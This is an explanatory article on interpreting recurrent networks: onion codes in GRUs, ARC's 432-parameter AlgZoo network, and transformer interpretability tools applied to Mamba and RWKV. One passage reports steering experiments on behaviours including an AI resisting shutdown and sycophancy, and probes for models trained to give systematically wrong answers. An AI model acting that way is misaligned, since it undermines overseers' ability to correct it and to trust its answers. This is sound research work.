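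Fu and colleagues then trained linear probes to read each number's last digit from its vector. The probes scored 85 on the transformer and 78 on the Gated DeltaNet, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. They performed at chance on the LSTM, even though its ten-number pattern was stronger than the transformer's.

A one-dimensional code based on their proof shows how this can happen. Suppose a network stores the numbers 0 to 5 as 0, 1, 10, 11, 20 and 21. The values for odd numbers are 1 higher on average, which creates a pattern with a period of two, but no threshold separates odd from even. If the network stores them as 0, 1, 0.1, 1.1, 0.2 and 1.2, a threshold of 0.5 separates them. The period-two pattern is equally strong in both codes, but in the first, the values also rise by 10 from each pair to the next, which is more than the difference of 1 between odd and even.

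Recurrence doesn't explain the LSTM's failure, because the Gated DeltaNet is recurrent too, and the LSTM's probes improved when Fu and colleagues added residual connections, which let information bypass a layer. Even a count of how often each number occurs in the training text has the same repeating patterns. The modular addition results rest on more than these patterns, since both studies also removed frequencies and measured how much worse the networks performed.

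### Marking a token's position by its size

Linear probes, like most current interpretability methods, look for directions in a network's internal activity. These methods rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent features as directions. In the 2024 essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith distinguishes a weak version, that some features are directions, from a strong version, that all of them are. Smith considers the weak version well supported and the strong one much more speculative.

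The clock code does not fully fit the idea that a feature is a single direction, because an angle needs two. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues found circles in language models and showed that moving the internal state along a circle changed the output predictably. Still, a circle lies in a fixed plane, so an investigator who knows the plane can read the angle.

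Recurrent networks provide a more serious exception. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained GRUs to read up to nine tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then repeat them. During repetition, each token the network wrote became its next input. GRUs of every size tested, from 48 to 1,024 units, repeated 95% to 100% of the sequences exactly.

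Csordás and colleagues first expected each position in the sequence to have its own directions in the hidden state. To find them, they learned a rotation of the hidden state and assigned each rotated dimension to at most one position. They then replaced one position's dimensions with values from another run and checked whether the GRU output the expected sequence. When this failed on the smaller networks, they searched for directions that represented pairs of neighbouring tokens.

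The gates of the smallest networks suggested another way of encoding the sequence. In a 64-unit GRU, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each token entered the state at a smaller scale than the one before. In a 1,024-unit GRU, different units' gates closed sharply at different positions, and each unit kept the token from the position where its gate closed. Csordás and colleagues therefore tried to replace a token by subtracting its vector and adding the new token's vector, both scaled for the position.

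| Hidden units | Success with single-token directions | Success with token-pair directions | Success with scaled vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Csordás and colleagues call the code of the small networks an onion representation, because the network peels off one token at a time. They also built a toy version in which each token has 0.4 times the scale of the one before. To follow it with two symbols, let A be the vector (1, 0) and B be (0, 1). The sequence "AB" gives

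1 · (1, 0) + 0.4 · (0, 1) = (1, 0.4)

The larger number belongs to A, so the network writes A. It then reads A back in and subtracts it, leaving (0, 0.4). B now has the larger number, so the network writes B. To change the second token to A, an investigator would add 0.4 · (A − B), or (0.4, −0.4), to the original state (1, 0.4). This gives (1.4, 0), the state for "AA".

A linear probe can read the first token from this state but not the second. The first coordinate is 0 for "BB", 0.4 for "BA", 1 for "AB" and 1.4 for "AA". A threshold of 0.7 separates sequences that start with B from those that start with A. In the same order, the second tokens are B, A, B and A, so no single threshold can classify more than three of the four correctly. The two coordinates always add up to 1.4, so a probe along another direction does no better.

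The inputs can be recovered from the state because they come from a short list, whereas those behind the 5.61 in the one-unit linear network could have been any numbers. The scales of the later tokens add up to less than that of the first, even if all the later tokens are the same. The scales shrink fast, and a ninth token would have a scale of about 0.0007. Csordás and colleagues found that GRUs could still use such codes with 16-bit numbers, perhaps because many units store copies.

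The table also shows that changing the scale works on large networks, which do have separate directions for each position, so this result alone cannot identify an onion code. Csordás and colleagues suspect that their method can imitate the large networks' gates because it learns a different rate of decay for every unit. The case for an onion code in the small networks also depends on the pattern of the gates, a further experiment with probes and the failure of both searches for directions.

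### Why the usual probes fail

Csordás and colleagues trained several decoders to recover the whole sequence from the state of the 64-unit GRUs. A linear probe recovered 1% of sequences correctly, and a small MLP recovered 4%. A new GRU trained as a decoder recovered 25% without its own output as input and 98% with it. A probe that subtracts each token after decoding it reached 97%. More flexible probes thus helped little unless they decoded one token at a time.

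The onion code also needed a second loop, which feeds the network's output back in as input. When Csordás and colleagues trained 64-unit GRUs that received only a blank token while repeating, the hidden state still carried the sequence, but the linear probe got 89% right and patching token pairs worked 95% of the time. Lack of space can't be the whole explanation for the onion code, because these networks were the same size and learned a code that a linear probe could mostly read.

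A failed linear probe doesn't always mean that the code is non-linear. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes for black and white pieces were right only 62% to 75% of the time, but probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%. The first probes had looked for the wrong feature. In the GRU study, searching for token pairs guarded against one such mistake.

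*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes how a network represents features from how they can be read. The toy onion state represents features linearly, since it is a sum of vectors, one for each token in its position. But the vectors for "A in first place" and "A in second place" point in the same direction and differ only in length, so a linear probe can't separate them.

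The same problem would affect sparse autoencoders, which learn a long list of directions and rewrite each state as a sum of a few of them. An autoencoder could correctly decompose the state for "AB" into A with strength 1 and B with strength 0.4. An investigator who took strength to mean how clearly a token was present would learn which tokens were in the sequence but not their order, and would read "AA" as a single, very strong A.

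A recurrent network can also encode an input's age using size and direction together. Sharma (2025), in *The Computational Role of Complex Representations in RNNs*, studied networks that had to repeat their input after a fixed delay. In a linear network with two units, the best arrangement was a spiral, in which each step rotates and shrinks the stored inputs. Sharma also proved that one non-linear design satisfies the linear representation hypothesis when inputs are extremely rare, so loops don't always produce codes that linear methods miss.

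### Larger recurrent and feedforward models

It is still unknown whether large models use onion codes. Csordás and colleagues tested only GRUs, and they say the code suits recalling a sequence in order or in reverse, but not looking up items in any order. It may therefore be of little use for ordinary text. The only recurrent network in Lee and colleagues' table of evidence for and against the hypothesis is the GRU from that study.

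Results from Mamba are indirect. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) finds that a token's contribution decays exponentially with distance. This decay is consistent with an onion code, which needs decreasing scales, but ordinary forgetting would also produce it. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports little success using the raw state of a 130-million-parameter Mamba as a summary of text. The model's output vectors also pointed in very similar directions, which could make probing harder regardless of how the model encodes information.

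Other results favour more familiar codes. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) examined small Mamba models trained to recall which value went with which key. Their states looked uninterpretable until a projection onto the vocabulary revealed the stored pairs. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) reads intermediate concepts from the states of several Mamba versions with a method based on Jacobians, although changing the state alone produced the requested answer in only 16 of 90 trials on Mamba-3. (A later section discusses such methods, including sparse autoencoder features that Mamba shares with transformers.)

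Nobody has clearly shown an onion code in a transformer either. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites Csordás and colleagues for onion-like codes in "reduced-scale LLMs" as well as recurrent networks, but that team experimented only on GRUs. An onion code would also be less useful in a transformer, since attention can return to earlier tokens. Csordás and colleagues still think such codes could emerge in transformers, because large language models have to fit a huge number of features into a relatively small residual stream.

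*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* also mentions that layer normalisation may lead transformers to encode information in directions, because it repeatedly rescales their internal vectors and so would erase information stored in a vector's overall length. This matters less for onion codes, which depend on the relative sizes of the tokens within one vector. Doubling (1, 0.4) gives (2, 0.8), and A is still 2.5 times as large as B. Csordás and colleagues' onion probe applies layer normalisation before it decodes each token, and it still recovered 97% of the sequences from the 64-unit GRUs.

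## A 432-parameter recurrent network that is still not fully explained

A recurrent network with 16 units is so small that all its weights fit on one printed page. Size therefore can't account for gaps in an explanation of the network, as it could for a language model.

*AlgZoo* is a collection of small RNNs and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, released it in January 2026 with a write-up by Jacob Hilton. ARC has spent by far the most time on RNNs that read a sequence of numbers and report the position of the second-largest. For 4, 7, 2, 3, the answer is the first position. The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next one it worked on seriously has 432 parameters, and ARC failed to understand it fully.

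### Predicting accuracy from the weights

ARC counts something as an explanation of a network if it yields a mechanistic estimate of the network's performance, meaning one deduced from the network's structure rather than measured on examples. A very crude mechanistic estimate, which requires no analysis of the network, is that a network choosing among ten positions is right 10% of the time.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates how mechanistic estimates differ from ordinary sampling. Suppose a rough calculation suggests that a network's average output is 0, but 100 test inputs all give 1. Ordinary sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimate can include those 100 results but can't assume that untested inputs behave the same way. With 1,024 possible inputs, the estimate would be 100/1,024, or about 0.1, until someone finds a reason in the weights for the network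 to output 1 everywhere. ARC admits it has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

One way to score such an estimate is to compare its squared error with that of random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to beat on tiny networks. A run of the 432-parameter network takes about 2,900 multiplications, so 10,000 runs take less than 30 million and typically estimate its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points.

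ARC's other score is surprise accounting, which Hilton had described in a 2024 post. It is measured in bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question adds one bit if both answers seemed equally likely beforehand. Finding that two numbers agree to within one part in 2,048 adds 11 bits, because 2¹¹ is 2,048. The total covers every surprising fact the explanation relies on, plus whatever the explanation leaves surprising about the network's accuracy. ARC considers a network fully understood when this total is as low as the number of bits of optimisation used to select it, which can't exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights.

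This standard is looser than the usual one in that no person has to be able to understand the explanation. ARC expects that explanations of large networks may be as long and incomprehensible as the networks themselves. But a clear description of the algorithm isn't enough unless it also predicts how often the network is wrong. ARC notes that earlier researchers aimed for full understanding on the task of modular addition, but it doesn't think the field is close to fully understanding the AlgZoo networks.

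### Ten parameters and six regions

The RNNs have no gates and use ReLU as their nonlinearity. The hidden state starts at zero, and after the last input an output matrix turns it into one score per position. The smallest network that ARC discusses in detail has two hidden units, reads two numbers, and has ten parameters.

ARC also built an ideal version by hand that is easy to follow. After the first number, x₀, the two units hold ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀), so the first stores the number if it is positive and the second stores its absolute value if it is negative. After the second number, x₁, they hold ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). With inputs of 3 and 5, the state goes from (3, 0) to (2, 0). The output matrix gives the first position a score of 2 and the second a score of −2, which is correct because 3 is the smaller number.

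The trained network has the same pattern of signs but less tidy values. To explain it, ARC used the fact that each ReLU is either on or off. As long as the pattern of on and off stays the same, the whole network is linear, and the set of inputs that share a pattern is called a linear region. This network has six. In each, the difference between its two scores is

a x₀ − b x₁

where a and b are positive and depend on the region. Four regions lie entirely on one side of the line x₀ = x₁, so there it is enough to check which coefficient is larger. The line runs through the other two, where a and b have to be almost equal.

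| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights, and whether each of the four recurrent weights is larger than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger in four regions | 4 |
| That the coefficients agree to one part in 2,048 in two regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

The error rate calculated from these facts is about one in 13,000 inputs, very close to the measured rate. A similar estimate from sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs. ARC says 40 bits "plausibly matches" the amount of optimisation that produced the network, but it didn't measure that amount, so the verdict of full understanding is less exact than the 40-bit figure makes it seem. The loop also plays almost no part here, because the network applies its recurrent weights to a non-zero state only once.

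With four units and three inputs, the network has 32 parameters and an accuracy of 98.5%. ARC no longer considered a region-by-region check good enough, so it used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of calculations, roughly matching the efficiency of sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands the network, though it says this is less clear. It also built a network with 99.99% accuracy by hand. Knowing a good solution to the task is not enough to explain the trained network, because the explanation also has to account for the 1.5% of cases that the network gets wrong.

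### Following a maximum through the loop

The 432-parameter network has 16 units, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Instead of checking its regions, ARC looked for neurons with an identifiable role. It found that neurons 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other units. After rescaling, their updates are approximately

n₂ ← ReLU(n₂ + n₄)

n₄ ← ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄)

where x is the new input and the values on the right come from the previous step. Three more neurons build on these two:

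n₆ ← ReLU(n₂ − x)

n₇ ← ReLU(n₂ + n₄ − x)

n₁ ← ReLU(n₂ + n₄ + n₆ − n₇ − x)

Here is what they do with the sequence 4, 7, 2, 3.

| Input | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Neuron 2 holds the largest number before the current one, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the current number exceeds it. Their sum is the running maximum, which goes 4, 7, 7, 7.

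Each of the other three neurons holds a maximum minus the current input. Adding the final input, 3, back to neuron 7's value in the last row gives 7, the maximum of the whole sequence. The same step gives 7 for neuron 6, the maximum without the third number, and 4 for neuron 1, the maximum without the second number. Leaving out the second number lowers the maximum from 7 to 4, so the second number is the largest and the runner-up is 4.

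ARC proves by induction that the sum of neurons 2 and 4 is the maximum so far. If that sum is m when the next input x arrives, neuron 2 becomes m and neuron 4 becomes ReLU(x − m), which equals max(x, m) − m, so their new sum is max(x, m). The loop shortens this part of the explanation because the weights are the same at every step, so one argument covers all ten. In a feedforward network with separate weights for each layer, a researcher would have to find such a pair in every layer and check each one.

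But these five neurons can't solve the task alone. If the sequence is 2, 7, 4, 3, they end at exactly the same values, although the second-largest number is now third in the sequence instead of first. Something else in the state has to record where the 4 was.

Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, and ARC could not work out their roles. ARC extended the leave-one-out idea into a hand-built network that computes all ten such maxima and reaches 99% accuracy, but that network needs 22 neurons, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's 16 neurons to them. The weights in the equations above are also rounded, and the rounding errors matter more for neurons that depend on several others. Because the description doesn't account for those errors, it can't be used to predict the trained network's 95.3% accuracy.

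### Why checking every region fails

A ReLU network with H units and T steps can have at most 2^(H·T) on-off patterns, according to the code of candle-mi, an independent software library that includes tools for the AlgZoo networks. That limit is 16 for the 10-parameter network, 4,096 for the 32-parameter network, and 2¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁴⁸, for the 432-parameter network. The actual number of regions is smaller (six instead of 16 in the first case), but ARC expects it to grow exponentially with depth. If each weight takes 32 bits, the 432 weights occupy 13,824 bits, and an explanation that uses even one bit per region would soon exceed that. A few matrix multiplications can add up a trillion paths through a linear network, but a ReLU network has a separate linear rule for each region.

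A small example shows how repetition multiplies regions. The rule

x ← ReLU(2x) − ReLU(4x − 2)

folds the interval from 0 to 1 in half and stretches it back to full length. Its graph rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so it has two straight pieces. Applying the rule twice gives four pieces, and ten times gives 1,024.

A ten-layer feedforward network with this fold in every layer would produce the same 1,024 pieces, because the exponential growth comes from depth, whether or not the layers share weights. This growth is a practical problem for feedforward networks too. According to *Fast and Exact Enumeration of Deep Networks Partitions Regions* (2024), researchers had previously computed the regions of deep networks only on two- or three-dimensional slices of the input space, or estimated them by random sampling.

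A large number of regions can still have a short explanation. In this example, "fold the interval in half ten times" describes all 1,024 regions. The running-maximum neurons allow a similarly short explanation of part of the 432-parameter network, but nobody has found one for the whole network.

### Partial solutions from readers

ARC challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. To prevent lucky guesses, ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the error over many altered networks.

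Some readers of the post made progress in the comments. One found that the recurrent input to neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 closely follows a weighted mix of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest arrived. The fit had an overall R² of 0.992, where 1 is perfect. The reader had not examined most of the other neurons and did not know how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

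Another reader, Martin Keane, sorted the neurons into groups such as comparators and "wave neurons". Disabling almost any neuron hurt accuracy badly, so the unexplained ones matter too. Setting every input except the two largest to zero raised accuracy to 100%, which suggests that the network's errors come from interference from the other eight numbers.

Keane then described how the network might encode the position. The state moves along a spiral with each step, and the output weights translate its angle into a position. A smaller shift distinguishes whether the largest or second-largest number came first. For each pair of positions, Keane worked out which ReLUs were on and multiplied the later steps into a single matrix. Ten positions allow 90 such pairs, which is manageable. But the resulting formula uses only the two largest numbers, so it seems to leave out the interference behind the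 errors.

In a reply, someone asked whether this could become a mechanistic estimate of accuracy, and pointed out that the correlations would have to be derived from the weights instead of measured in observed runs. Nobody appears to have published a complete explanation since.

### Feedforward networks under the same standard

AlgZoo doesn't provide a matched comparison between architectures. Its transformers solve a different task, finding the longest cycle in a permutation, and candle-mi lists them as attention-only. By its formula, a transformer with four-number vectors and four input tokens has 176 parameters, far more than the 32 in the largest network ARC claims to understand. ARC says that a mechanistic estimate as good as sampling would be a major breakthrough for most of the larger AlgZoo models. But ARC has spent much less time on the transformers, so the fact that they remain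 unexplained is weak evidence about how hard they are to explain.

Later progress has been on feedforward networks with random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that predicts a network's average output by passing statistics such as means and correlations from layer to layer, without running the network on any input. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method was sometimes as accurate as sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation.

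ARC expects random RNNs to be much harder than random MLPs because an RNN uses the same weights at every step. ARC thinks this lets interesting structure arise by chance far more easily. For example, suppose a weight is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. The product of ten independent weights averages 1, but a single weight multiplied by itself ten times averages about 28.8, so an estimate that treated every step as independent would be far too low.

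Training makes both architectures harder to analyze. The MLP method starts from bell-curve approximations that hold for random weights, and training can make small departures from them important. When ARC announced a contest to improve the method, it said that the method's estimates also break down as depth grows, and that trained networks are challenging "even for tiny models". In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, bets that explaining what a trained network does is not much harder than training it, though he puts the chance that this is true below 50%.

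## Applying transformer methods to Mamba

ARC's 432-parameter network was hard to analyse partly because its hidden state passed through ReLUs at every step. Mamba, a language model that Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, has no nonlinear function between one hidden state and the next. It also predicted text about as well as transformers of the same size, so researchers soon tried analysing it with the tools they had built for transformers.

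Many transformer tools worked on Mamba with little change. This is weaker evidence than it seems that they can handle loops, because Mamba loops only over time. For each token, its layers run once each, in order, and add their results to a residual stream, as a transformer's layers do. Most of the borrowed tools read or change that stream.

### Each output as a sum over earlier tokens

A Mamba layer has many channels, each with a small state of its own. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, start from the rule for one channel:

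h(t) = A(t) h(t−1) + B(t) x(t)

y(t) = C(t) h(t)

Here x(t) is the channel's input at token t and y(t) is its output. A(t) determines how much of the old state survives, B(t) how strongly the input enters, and C(t) how the layer reads the state. If the state starts at zero, substituting each step into the next gives, for the third token,

y(3) = C(3) A(3) A(2) B(1) x(1) + C(3) A(3) B(2) x(2) + C(3) B(3) x(3)

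The output is a sum with one term for each token so far. In general, the weight of token j in the output at token i is

α(i, j) = C(i) · A(i) · A(i−1) · … · A(j+1) · B(j)

These weights form a matrix with a row for each output and a column for each input. It has the same layout as a transformer's attention pattern, so Ali and colleagues call it hidden attention. The one-unit linear network with inputs 1, 2 and 3 also has such a matrix, with last row 0.81, 0.9, 1.

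Unlike a transformer's attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1 in each row, Mamba's can be negative and have any total. Mamba also has far more attention matrices. One of the image models that Ali and colleagues studied has 384 channels, and each part of a channel's state contributes its own matrix, whereas the comparable transformer has three attention heads. Ali and colleagues therefore average over channels to get one map per layer, but a strong negative weight in one channel can then cancel a strong positive weight in another, hiding both.

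The averaged maps are still useful for separating the main object in a photograph from its background, as Ali and colleagues showed. The simplest maps classified 67.6% of pixels correctly for Mamba and 59.7% for the transformer. A more elaborate method that also uses gradients reversed the order, with 74.7% for Mamba and 79.3% for the transformer. Ali and colleagues caution that such scores can't show which model is more explainable.

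### Weights that depend on the text

In older state-space models such as S4, the coefficients A, B and C are the same at every step, so one fixed matrix describes how a layer mixes tokens in any text. Mamba computes new coefficients for every token. Much depends on a step size Δ(t), a positive number that the layer derives from the current token:

A(t) = exp(−Δ(t) a)

B(t) = Δ(t) b(t)

The number a is positive and fixed after training, while b(t) also depends on the token. A large step size clears most of the old state and writes the new input strongly, while a small one leaves the state almost unchanged.

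Suppose that a, b and C are all 1 and that three tokens have step sizes of 1, 0.1 and 0.5. Their weights in the third output are 0.55, 0.06 and 0.5. Replacing the middle token with one whose step size is 2 changes the weights to 0.08, 1.21 and 0.5. The new token reduces the first token's weight by 85%, but no entry in the matrix records that effect. The matrix shows exactly how the layer combined its inputs on one run, but not why it used those weights.

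MambaLRP has the same gap, and so do attribution graphs of transformers, so the loop leaves Mamba no worse off in this respect.

The matrix omits two further steps. Before the state update, a short convolution blends each token with up to three tokens before it and applies a nonlinear function to the result. Each column of the matrix therefore corresponds to a blend of neighbouring tokens, which later caused problems for researchers who wanted to remove a single token's influence. After the update, a gate multiplies the output.

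### Steering vectors, lenses and probes

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) of EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, ran the first broad test of transformer interpretability tools on recurrent models in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*. They applied three tools to Mamba and RWKV, another recurrent language model with an update simple enough to train efficiently.

One tool was the steering vector, which changes a model's behaviour without retraining it. Paulo and colleagues took multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, such as whether a model would resist being shut down, and completed each question once with the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the other answer. The steering vector for a layer is the average difference between the model's internal vectors at that layer in the two cases. Adding it to the residual stream should make the behaviour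 more likely, and subtracting it should make the behaviour less likely.

Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters, for survival instinct. In BTLM, a transformer of similar size and with similar training data, the largest change was 0.2, for hallucination. Steering had little effect on sycophancy or refusal in either model. At about 7 billion parameters, RWKV responded less strongly than the transformer Llama 2 for some behaviours, but more steadily as the strength of the steering vector changed. All these comparisons use whichever layer gave the largest effect, so the effect at a layer chosen in advance would probably be smaller.

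The tuned lens translates the residual stream at each layer into a prediction of the next token, using a small linear map trained for that layer to match the model's final prediction. A simpler version, the logit lens, applies the model's own output matrix with no extra training. In both Mamba and RWKV, as in transformers, the tuned lens made better predictions than the logit lens at every layer and improved steadily with depth. Mamba's early layers mostly returned the input token, probably because Mamba uses the same matrix to read and write tokens. The tuned lens was expected to work on Mamba because it follows a prediction through the layers, and Mamba is not recurrent across layers.

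The third test measured whether a probe can find the right answer inside a model that gives a wrong one. Paulo and colleagues trained versions of Mamba and BTLM on 11 tasks to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. They then trained probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob, scoring them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

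Six kinds of probe had average scores of 0.71 to 0.78 on Mamba and 0.66 to 0.75 on BTLM. (The BTLM range uses 0.71 for one probe, the average of its results on the separate tasks, rather than the 0.52 in the summary table.) On two of the arithmetic tasks, nearly all the probes were close to chance in both models. A related detector, meant to flag the prompts with Bob as unusual, scored slightly lower on Mamba (0.76 to 0.82) than on BTLM (0.81 to 0.85). This test did not include RWKV.

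These differences are small and point in both directions. They suggest that recurrence over time does little harm to methods that work on the residual stream, at least at this size.

### Steering through the state

Researchers can also intervene on a recurrent model's hidden state, which a transformer lacks. Paulo and colleagues calculated the same average difference for that state and added it there, a method they call state steering.

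The formula for the attention weights shows why one addition can last. If someone adds a vector s to a channel's state at token t, and the coefficients stay the same, the output at a later token i changes by

C(i) · A(i) · A(i−1) · … · A(t+1) · s

The effect of a steering vector added to the recurrent state fades at the same rate as any other information in that state. Ordinary steering adds its vector at every token the model generates, whereas Paulo and colleagues could add a state vector once, at the last token before the answer.

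Researchers asked the 7-billion-parameter RWKV for a story about dogs. A vector made from "Use French" minus "Write in English" produced a story in French, and one made from "Write about hate" minus "Write about love" produced a story about sullen, unfriendly dogs. The output depended heavily on the strength of the vector. Steering towards the style of a text message produced a few excited sentences at strength 1, but only "U ok?" at strength 2. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often the method works.

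On the multiple-choice questions, steering the state worked in both recurrent models. Combining it with ordinary steering usually increased the effect slightly, but the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the two separate effects. Paulo and colleagues suggest that ordinary steering already changes the state, because the state takes its input from the residual stream.

Shifting a general tendency is probably easier than replacing one specific thought. In the Mamba-3 trials described earlier, changing the state alone seldom replaced a specific thought.

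### Who received the necklace

Steering and probing don't require knowing how a model computes its answer. A stricter comparison requires a circuit for the same task in both transformers and Mamba, and indirect-object identification is one of the few tasks where researchers have looked for circuits in both.

In one prompt from the Mamba study, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren visit an office, and the text ends with "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to". The right continuation is "Lucas", the only name that appears once. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues described a circuit for a two-name version of this task in GPT-2 small, an early transformer. Some of its attention heads detect that a name has occurred before. Others use this information to steer later heads away from the repeated name, and the later heads copy the remaining name to the output.

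Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, studied a Mamba model with 370 million parameters and 48 layers, which did the task correctly about 96% of the time. They used three names because they found that the task was too simple with two, which made the results misleading.

Layer 39 was a bottleneck. When the researchers patched in values from a prompt with a changed name, the inputs to layers 0 and 39 had the largest effects. They then corrupted the information that every layer receives from other tokens, and restored one layer at a time until accuracy reached about 90%. Layer 39 was always the first layer they had to restore, and layer 15 was also in every final set of restored layers. Layer 0 was absent from 82% of these sets, so it probably matters for processing each token separately.

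The convolution in layer 39 moves each name's information forward by one position, so "Lucas" enters the state at the next token, "and". Ensign and Garriga-Alonso established this by patching the convolution's inputs one slot at a time. At the token after a name, the slot that mattered was the one for the previous token. They don't know why the shift occurs.

To find out how the state stores names, they averaged the vectors that enter layer 39's state update for each name in each position. They then subtracted the average for the current name, added the average for another, and let the model continue. In more than 95% of cases, the new name scored higher than the original. This is good evidence that the model represents names as vectors that can be added and subtracted. However, Mamba computes its coefficients from the same vectors, so a swap may also change how strongly the layer writes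 to the state, and the test doesn't fully isolate how the state stores names.

Averages from the first three name positions were interchangeable, but they did not work well in the fourth and fifth positions, where names appear for the second time. So the model seems to mark a repeated name before it reaches layer 39's state. Layer 39's convolution can't do this, because it reaches back only two tokens in practice. (Its slot for the third token back is always zero, probably because of a bug in the training code.) Some earlier layer must therefore compare the names. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso have not explained how it does so, or how the layers after 39 turn the result into a word.

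This gap makes the Mamba account much less complete than the one for GPT-2. The main difficulty of the task is recognising the repeated name, and researchers know which heads do this in GPT-2. But the two studies differ in effort and in the number of names, so the gap may have little to do with recurrence.

Mamba's recurrence did make it easier to trace how information moves between tokens. In a transformer, the last token can attend directly to "Lucas", so no token in between has to carry the name, whereas in Mamba's layer 39 the name has to remain in the state at every step. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso patched the state at one token after another and found that the answer depended on it from the token after the name up to the last token. Hybrid models such as Jamba, which combine Mamba layers with attention layers, would lose part of this advantage because information can bypass the state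 through attention.

### Where the models recall a fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) ran much the same factual recall experiments on a Mamba model and on Pythia, a transformer, each with 2.8 billion parameters. They followed methods that Kevin Meng and colleagues had used on GPT models in 2022.

Given "Michael Jordan professionally played", the model should answer "basketball". With Pelé as the subject, it should answer "soccer". Sharma and colleagues copied one internal vector at a time from the first run into the second and measured how much of the lost probability returned:

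effect = (p(patched) − p(corrupted)) / (p(clean) − p(corrupted))

If the probability of "basketball" is 0.8 in the clean run, 0.1 with Pelé and 0.45 after patching, the effect is 0.5.

Across 400 facts, two places stood out in Mamba, as they had in GPT models: the last token of the subject in the early and middle layers, and the last token of the prompt in the late layers. The shift from the first to the second was even sharper than in Pythia. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the task causes this pattern, whatever the architecture. A model that processes text from left to right can't identify the subject for certain until the name ends, which is when looking up facts about the person becomes useful.

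The parts inside a Mamba layer matched those of a transformer layer less well. In GPT models, MLPs have their main effect at the subject and attention at the end of the prompt. The output of Mamba's state update had strong effects only at the end, as attention does. No part of Mamba acted mainly at the subject with comparable strength, so Mamba has no clear equivalent of the transformer's fairly neat division between MLPs that look up a fact and attention that moves it.

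ROME, a method Meng and colleagues used to edit facts in transformers, also works in Mamba. It treats a weight matrix W as a store that maps a key k, which represents the subject, to a value. It adds a simple matrix D chosen so that (W + D)k gives a new value that leads the model to say, for instance, that Emmanuel Macron is the president of England. In transformers, W belongs to an MLP. Mamba has no MLPs, but Sharma and colleagues could insert facts by changing any of three matrices in a range of early and middle layers.

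Editing the layer's output matrix gave the best results overall, including on reworded questions. This matrix comes after the state update, so editing it leaves that layer's loop untouched. In early layers, edits to the matrix that feeds the convolution and state update carried over poorly to reworded questions.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a single linear rule for each kind of fact could replace the model's computation from subject to answer. They built each rule by averaging Jacobians over five examples. The rule gave the right answer more than half the time for 10 of 26 kinds of fact in Mamba and 11 in Pythia. Both models had trouble with kinds of fact that have many possible answers.

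### An experiment that did not carry over

Researchers who study transformers often use attention knock-out, which prevents one token from attending to another. For example, if they suspect the last token gets the answer from "Jordan", they set the attention score for that pair to minus infinity, which makes the attention weight zero and leaves the other connections in place.

The implied attention matrix seems to offer the same option for Mamba. The state update is linear, so researchers can calculate exactly what the vector at "Jordan" contributes to the output at the last token, and subtract it. Sharma and colleagues tried this and found that the model could often still use information from that token.

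The convolution makes it hard to remove a single token's information from the sum. In this model it reads four tokens at a time, so each token also affects the vectors at the next three positions, and four terms of the sum contain some of its information. Removing one term leaves the information in the other three, and the nonlinear function after the convolution makes it hard to work out how much of those three terms came from that token.

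Sharma and colleagues had to use a less selective method. They replaced a token's input to the convolution and state update with an average vector, in ten neighbouring layers at a time, which stops the token from passing information to any later token through those layers. Blocking the tokens outside the subject in the early-middle layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 50%. Blocking the subject hurt predictions in the first layers, where the model combines the tokens of multi-token names, and again around layers 43 to 48, where it seems to pass the fact to later tokens.

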